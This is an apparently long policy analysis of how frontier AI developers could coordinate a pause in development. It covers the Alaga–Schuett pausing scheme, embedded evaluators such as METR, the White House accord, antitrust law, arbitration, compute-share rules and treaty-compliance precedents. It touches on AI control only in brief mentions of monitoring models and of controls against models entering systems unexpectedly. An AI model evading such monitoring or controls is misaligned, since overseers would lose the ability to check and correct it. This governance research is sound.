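1. Testers examine each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
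3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one the first model failed.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are published, so participating companies would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

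Alaga and Schuett leave two important points undefined, namely which test result counts as a failure and when two models are "similar". They want a high threshold for failure, because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. Similarity is also hard to judge. If one company's model fails a test of hacking ability, it is unclear whether a rival with a smaller model trained on much the same data would have to stop. Two models could be alike in design, size, training data or compute, and the companies would have strong reasons to disagree about which of these matters.

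The scheme also makes each company more likely to be stopped by a false alarm. Suppose five companies each have a model tested four times a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and each such pause would stop all five companies. Running a second test before the other companies had to stop would reduce unnecessary pauses but delay necessary ones.

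Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What binds the developers | Who checks compliance | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
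| Required pausing | Law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is easy to start, but companies that run their own tests can run them, deliberately or not, in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. Under a pausing agreement, an outside organisation would run the tests and an independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts, would settle disputes. Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would sign. They also point out that a company could pay the penalty and keep training.

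They consider the mutual auditor the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. One organisation would apply the same tests to every company, tell the others when one failed, and decide when work could resume. This would give the auditor great power, since a pause could cost a company billions of dollars. Letting each company choose its own auditor would spread the power, but the auditors would then have to agree on a threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

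### From shared warnings to a conditional offer

Companies have so far agreed mainly to share information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works. Alaga and Schuett had wanted the Forum to go much further and require members to commit to pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already public.

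Anthropic made a more ambitious offer in June 2026, in an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. If the other developers at or near the frontier stopped in a way it could verify, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". This was a statement of what it expected to do, not a promise. Anthropic wanted the pause to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and said the terms would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but the essay did not specify these.

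In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop anything in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three escalating steps, the first of which was to place outside evaluators in each company. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he also wanted an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss slowing down together. Within hours, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed versions of the idea.

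### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might be better than the usual test of a finished model just before release. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because it happened during development and a test of the finished model could not have prevented it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this work itself.

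Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR is the most advanced. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

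These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. The company presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord on AI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. He hopes OpenAI will treat them as a first stage.

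The companies still choose their own evaluators, and nobody has settled how to pay for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That investment could create an evaluation profession large enough to cover the industry but dependent on its money.

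Embedded evaluators could supply much of the evidence that a joint pause would need. They could see whether training had stopped and ask the staff about it, which would be far simpler than measuring a data centre's power use from outside. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only METR, then called ARC Evals, was capable of acting as a mutual auditor. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the terms Anthropic has described concern access and publication, and do not let METR stop a training run at Anthropic because a model at OpenAI has failed a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies do not give the findings much weight in their decisions.

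### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor and have a board committee review the results.

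The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

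The accord contains no speed limit and no penalty for a company that misses a date. Each company reports to its own board, so OpenAI cannot learn through the accord whether Google has kept its word. The accord could still make a later agreement easier, since a company that already has an auditor and working controls could prove more quickly that it had paused.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

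Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But under the per se rule, they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. The per se rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

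A joint pause closely resembles a limit on output, because competitors would agree not to develop or sell certain products for a time. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. It made an exception for the restrictions imposed by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, but the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. AI companies would find the exception hard to use, since they can sell AI without agreeing to pause.

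A court might also reject safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that an industry could not set aside Congress's judgment that competition is good for the public.

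Felstead shows that the antitrust risk depends on the form of coordinated pausing. A company that independently decides to pause has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. A contract between competitors is at considerable risk of being condemned under the per se rule. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, particularly if the tests are objective, but a failed test at one company would still reduce what another could sell.

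The features that would make a pause credible would also make it easier to prosecute. To trust a pause, each company would want written commitments, notice of failed tests, access for inspectors and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff under Section 1 has to prove that an agreement exists, and the written record would prove it. Companies could reduce the legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but then, as in the first table, neither would know whether the other had stopped.

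Some lawyers think a safety agreement between laboratories could survive an antitrust challenge. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that support legitimate cooperation. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have harmed their case by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated delayed releases as a side effect. His advice is sensible for sharing tests and warnings, but it would help less with a contract whose main clause was a promise to stop training.

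A lawsuit reported on 21 September already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show more than similar public statements, because the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. The companies would lose that defence if they signed an agreement to pause. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases recover three times their loss. If a six-month pause cost 50 million subscribers $5 a month each, their loss would be $1.5 billion and the companies would face damages of $4.5 billion.

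European law raises much the same problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if the companies can prove that the agreement brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A safety pause might meet the first two conditions if it prevented serious harm, but a long pause by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last.

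The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar agreement, according to Clubic. They had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. Their agreement withheld a public benefit, which makes it different from a pause meant to benefit the public. Still, the case shows that the Commission will act against an agreement about technology even if the agreement does not fix prices.

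### Ways to make a pause lawful

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would be a more immediate remedy than a new law. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. They could say that they will judge genuine safety agreements by the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials give their view of a particular proposal. Neither new guidance nor a business review would stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing.

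Congress could offer more protection through legislation, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution, though gridlock makes it difficult. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, with a time limit and outside review. Another example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would protect the warning in step 3 that a model had failed a test, but not the joint pause that followed.

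According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

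Ferguson's objection applies more to regulation than to a private pause, because companies outside the pause would be free to catch up. But a pause could be profitable for reasons unrelated to safety. The companies would save the cost of their next training runs and keep selling their current models with less pressure to improve them. In the table, both companies do better by slowing down together, and a court cannot easily tell how much of that gain comes from a safer world and how much from weaker competition. This is the best reason to have outsiders decide what triggers the pause and when it ends.

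Other officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The existing cybersecurity policy covers technical information about threats, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle how the law applies to release dates or the pace of development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published in November, still treated it as an open question whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

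An American exemption would also leave European law untouched. Companies that sell in both markets would need a defence in both.

### Could a private arbitrator settle disputes?

Even if Congress solved the antitrust problem and five laboratories signed a pausing agreement, one of them might claim that its new model is not "similar" to the one that failed. The agreement could send this question to arbitration, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, and commercial arbitration already has procedures for such disputes.

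Usually each side picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third. When five companies take three or four sides in a dispute, having an arbitration institution appoint all three arbitrators would be fairer. The panel would need a lawyer to run the proceedings and people who understand how developers train models. Most people with that knowledge work for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and a similar rule for arbitrators would have to bar equity in all five companies. METR and other evaluators should give evidence instead of sitting on the panel, because one side will often be challenging their tests.

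The arbitrators could do whatever the contract allowed, such as decide whether two models were similar, order a company to open its training logs, extend a pause or award money. They could also order interim measures, which are restrictions that apply until the case is decided. These would matter most, because training otherwise continues during the dispute. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to decide after receiving the file. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. A pausing agreement would therefore need a stricter rule, for example that the disputed work stops automatically when a party files a complaint. To discourage complaints meant only to delay a rival, the agreement could require a company whose complaint failed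 to pay for the lost time.

Arbitrators cannot enforce their own awards, so if the loser refuses to comply, the winner has to go to court. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitral awards. The Federal Arbitration Act imposes a similar requirement for awards between American companies with no relevant foreign connection. Courts do not normally review whether the arbitrators decided correctly. Under the Convention, they can refuse enforcement if, for example, the arbitrators exceeded their powers, a party had no chance to present its case, or the award conflicts with the public policy of the court's country.

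Courts can refuse to enforce an arbitration award that conflicts with public policy, which can include antitrust law. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court let arbitrators decide antitrust claims in an international case, but noted that American courts could review the matter when asked to enforce the award. The European Court of Justice went further in *Eco Swiss* (1999) and treated EU competition law as part of public policy. If the pause itself were an illegal cartel, an award ordering a company to obey it would probably be unenforceable. The winner would also have to show the agreement to a judge, and other plaintiffs might then learn of it. Arbitration therefore works only if the companies have first made the pause lawful by some other means.

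Interim orders can also be hard to enforce, because courts disagree about whether an order that does not finally decide anything counts as an award under the Convention. A Chinese laboratory could also argue that an order to stop training violated Chinese public policy, and Chinese courts would decide the question.

Financial penalties are a poor remedy even if courts are willing to enforce the agreement. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 billion from a secret training run, and its rivals have a 50 per cent chance of detecting and proving the violation. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the expected loss, and the rivals would struggle to prove a loss of that size. The companies could pay a deposit to a neutral bank beforehand, which would make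 the penalty easier to collect but tie up a great deal of money.

If a company secretly trained a model during an agreed pause, any damages would go to the other laboratories, although the public bears much of the risk from a dangerous model. The company would also still have the model after paying. An arbitrator could order it to delete the weights, but its researchers would remember which methods worked and could repeat the training without the failed experiments. A better order might delay the company's return to training. If secret training had put it two months ahead, it would have to wait two months longer than the others after the pause ended. Evaluators could check fairly easily that it had waited, though a company close to a decisive advantage might ignore the order.

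Arbitration would be most useful when the companies want the agreement to survive and the dispute is narrow, such as whether a training job was a forgotten test or whether a model counts as similar. A quick, confidential ruling from arbitrators both sides had accepted could prevent such a dispute from ending the pause.

### A legal limit on how companies use compute

A law requiring a pause would avoid much of this. Felstead points out that companies obeying a law are not conspiring, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for one. A regulator could inspect companies, fine them and seek court orders. A legal requirement is the fourth version of coordinated pausing, but a law could also require a pause before any model fails a test.

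The AI Futures Project proposes rules on how each company divides its compute. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the figures. In an emergency, the government could raise the share for outside customers to 100 per cent, which would stop frontier training while the companies continued to earn money.

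A company with a million H100-equivalents would still have 50,000 for its own development. At 40 per cent of full speed, these could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so the rule would slow a large developer without stopping it. According to the SemiAnalysis estimates mentioned earlier, training takes about 62 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, so a limit of 5 per cent would be about a twelvefold cut. If effective compute at the frontier otherwise grows fifteenfold a year, that cut would set a company back about 11 months. Slower experiments would add to the delay, because researchers would find better algorithms more slowly.

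A laboratory could get around the rule for customers by selling compute to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The project would therefore forbid laboratories to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do. Auditors would have to confirm that the customers were real.

Publication is meant to save the auditors from deciding whether each experiment is safety research or work that makes AI more capable. A company that used its safety share to build better models would pay the full cost and then give the results to its competitors. The project would start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it to 25 per cent if the system worked. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. Too much openness might lead companies to keep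 their best methods out of their safety research, making that research less useful.

The project prefers, in principle, a rule about risk itself. Several assessors would estimate how likely a company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require the estimate to stay below 1 per cent a month. The project admits that this limit is enormously high by the standards of other industries. If three companies each posed a separate 1 per cent risk every month, the combined risk would reach about 40 per cent in 17 months. Such estimates would also be hard to challenge. A company could show a court how many of its chips served customers, but neither side could prove that the risk was 0.8 per cent rather than 1.2, and an official could use that uncertainty against a company he disliked. Shares of compute measure danger more crudely, but they would leave a judge much less to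 decide.

Congress would have to pass the law, and the White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord. The law would also bind only companies under American jurisdiction. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted AI development, so a purely national rule could gain roughly that much time.

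## How existing treaties settle disputes over compliance

A national law cannot settle a dispute between two states over whether one has broken an agreement, as in the earlier example of the 500 chips and the forgotten test. States have handled similar disputes over missiles, uranium, nerve gas and trade by arguing in joint commissions, putting inspectors' findings to a vote of member states, giving one another the right to demand an inspection, and going to judges.

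| Case | Who could complain | Who decided, and by what vote | How long it took | Did the accused comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Either state | Both states, by agreement | Six years from complaint to admission | Yes, under a new leader |
| New START inspections | Either state | Both states, by agreement | Never settled | No |
| Iran's undeclared uranium | The agency's head, reporting to its board | A board of 35 states, by simple majority | Six years to a finding, 15 months more to a referral | No |
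| Syria's chemical attacks | Any member state | All member states, by two-thirds | Four years from attack to penalty | No, until the government fell |
| Colombia's duties on frozen fries | Any member state | Three panellists, then three arbitrators, by majority | Three years | Disputed |
| South China Sea | Any party to the treaty | Five arbitrators, by majority | Three and a half years | No |

### Joint commissions

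The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, mainly to deal with questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each country sent a commissioner with a staff of diplomats, military officers and technical experts, and they met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise a complaint. The commission had no neutral member and no power to issue rulings, so a question stayed open until both sides agreed on the answer.

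This worked for small problems. In the 1970s, the Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. The Americans complained that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles during flight tests, and the tracking soon stopped.

The commission was much less successful with a large radar that American satellites photographed in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. It did not restrict radars that track satellites. When the Americans complained that autumn, the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking satellites. The two sides disagreed about its purpose, and the Americans could not watch it in use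 because it was unfinished.

In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the radar almost certainly violated the treaty. The Soviets in turn accused the United States of violations over its radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987, the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the site and soon afterwards stopped construction. In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations, and the United States would not sign a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. The commission had given the two governments a place to argue, but it had not changed the Soviet position.

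New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had a similar body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it failed. The two countries paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to let them restart. The commission, which had last met in October 2021, could not take up the dispute because Russia would not attend. The US State Department reported to Congress in January 2023 that Russia was breaking the treaty. A month later, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but without inspections neither could confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

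According to Wasil and colleagues, earlier disputes under START I, the predecessor of New START, ended in agreement. A joint commission is quick to set up and good for keeping information secret, which would suit the United States and China. But it works only while both states want the treaty to survive, since either can block it by refusing to attend.

### A technical agency and a political board

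Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report any problem they find to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. Thirteen of the Board's 35 states hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22.

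Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides by a simple majority of those voting whether the state has failed to comply, and no member has a veto. It should then call on the state to correct the failure and must report the case to the UN Security Council, according to VCDNP (2023), the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The accused state has no real appeal, because the agency's standard agreement with each country sends other disputes to three arbitrators but expressly excludes the Board's findings on whether nuclear material may have gone missing.

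Findings of non-compliance are rare. VCDNP (2022) counted six in the agency's history, one of them against Iran.

The second Iranian case began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. From 2020 to 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. Its sixth, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found on 12 June 2025 that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The director general had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which were part of an organised secret programme until the early 2000s. Iran had given no technically credible explanation, and the inspectors could not tell whether the uranium had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden elsewhere.

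The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and with China and Russia voting against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). In a joint commission that decides by consensus, a single opponent could have blocked the finding. The Board also did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb, because failing to explain the uranium particles inspectors had found was itself a violation. A compute treaty could likewise make it a violation to leave a training job unexplained, so inspectors would not have to prove what its operator intended.

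Iran responded that day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The next day, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, that Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation, and that Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026.

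The Board still had not reported its finding to the Security Council. The Statute requires this, but the Board had left the timing open. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors said they had waited over a year to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The Board voted for a referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility". Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

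Iran denies breaking its obligations and blames any non-compliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help explain why inspectors have lost access since June 2025. But the Board based its finding on older uranium traces, which the attacks cannot explain (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

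The IAEA said in its latest report, from 13 November, that it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Of the facilities Iran has declared, inspectors have recently seen only the Bushehr power plant. They do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they had planned to visit on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency has been unable to check what happened to this uranium for a year and a half, as four Western governments complained in a statement quoted in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*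 (2026). Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

### Challenge inspections and the case of Syria

Treaties can give their members stronger inspection rights than the Iranian case might suggest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, must give that state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

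The host can still negotiate over which buildings the inspectors enter, and may wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting them inside the area. It can also remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation by other means. These rules suit a chemical plant, where inspectors can take a sample from a pipe without reading anyone's files, but in a data centre, logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence.

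As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection. A state that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence sources and may face an accusation in return. If the inspectors find nothing, they may seem to clear a guilty government. Researchers at Uppsala University add that states tend not to use such rights when a great power protects the suspected violator.

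Syria had such a protector in Russia. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients for destruction. In 2014, reports of chlorine attacks began. The OPCW's director general sent a fact-finding mission instead of a challenge inspection. The mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015, the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. Investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal.

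In June 2018, the convention's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff identify the culprits. In April 2020, the staff concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, but it did not. In April 2021, the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

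This penalty was mild for nerve gas attacks, and it came four years after them. Wasil and colleagues still considered the matter largely unresolved in 2024. That December, rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and the new government invited the OPCW's teams back in. The procedure had established who was responsible despite Russia's opposition, but it did not make Assad's government cooperate.

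### Courts and arbitrators

World Trade Organization (WTO) members can bring complaints against one another without anyone else's approval. If talks fail, usually after 60 days, the complaining state can ask for a panel of three independent experts. Before 2019, the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a permanent group of seven judges who sat three to a case. Members adopted each ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Because the loser could not veto a ruling, the WTO system was one of the strongest courts that states have created.

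The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was vulnerable because appointing its judges required every member's consent. The United States argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019, only one judge remained, too few to hear a case. The Appellate Body now has no judges, but a state that loses before a panel can still appeal to it, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal force.

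Two complaints that the European Union brought to the World Trade Organization (WTO) a week apart in November 2019 show the difference a working appeal system makes. One challenged Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The panel ruled for the EU three years later, but Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members, so the case remains unfinished. The other challenged Colombia's extra duties on frozen fries from three European countries. Colombia and the EU both belonged to a substitute appeal system that a group of WTO members, including China, had set up in 2020. Its members agree to send their appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool, who aim to decide within 90 days. The arbitrators met that target and largely upheld the ruling against Colombia in December 2022. Colombia later said it had complied, but the EU disagreed and opened a new complaint in 2024.

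The substitute binds only states that have joined it, and the United States has not. It would not have helped in the WTO dispute most relevant to compute governance, China's December 2022 complaint about American export controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO, and the case stalled in talks.

In January 2013, the Philippines started arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both countries have joined the convention, which lets a member start arbitration without the other's consent to that particular case. The Philippines challenged China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration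 in 2006.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows arbitration to continue when one side stays away, as China did when the Philippines brought a case against it over the South China Sea. The president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed four of the five arbitrators, including the one China would normally have chosen. The arbitrators first decided that they could hear much of the case. In July 2016 they ruled unanimously that China's claim to historic rights had no legal basis where it exceeded what the convention allows. They also found that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. China declared the award "null and void". It let Filipino boats return to the shoal for a time when relations improved, but its coast guard later drove boats away with water cannon.

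The United States has behaved similarly. In the 1980s, it stopped taking part in a case that Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice, lost, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. So an arbitration clause can produce a clear ruling against either of the two leading AI powers, but past cases give little reason to expect the loser to accept it on a matter of national security.

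### What the Uppsala data show

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held a two-day online research sprint on arms control and AI. About 60 professionals, junior researchers and students worked in teams, using the centre's database of arms control agreements.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, 18 of 38 mechanisms rely on an international body. Such bodies use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour an international inspectorate for an AI treaty with many members, because hundreds of mutual inspections would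 be hard to organise and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same data to examine who handles accusations. International bodies run nine of the 13 challenge verification mechanisms but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. They conclude that an inspector's credibility matters most when states are in conflict. This is plausible, but the sample is small, and the data cover the powers written into treaties rather than how often states use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has contained such a power for decades without anyone using it.

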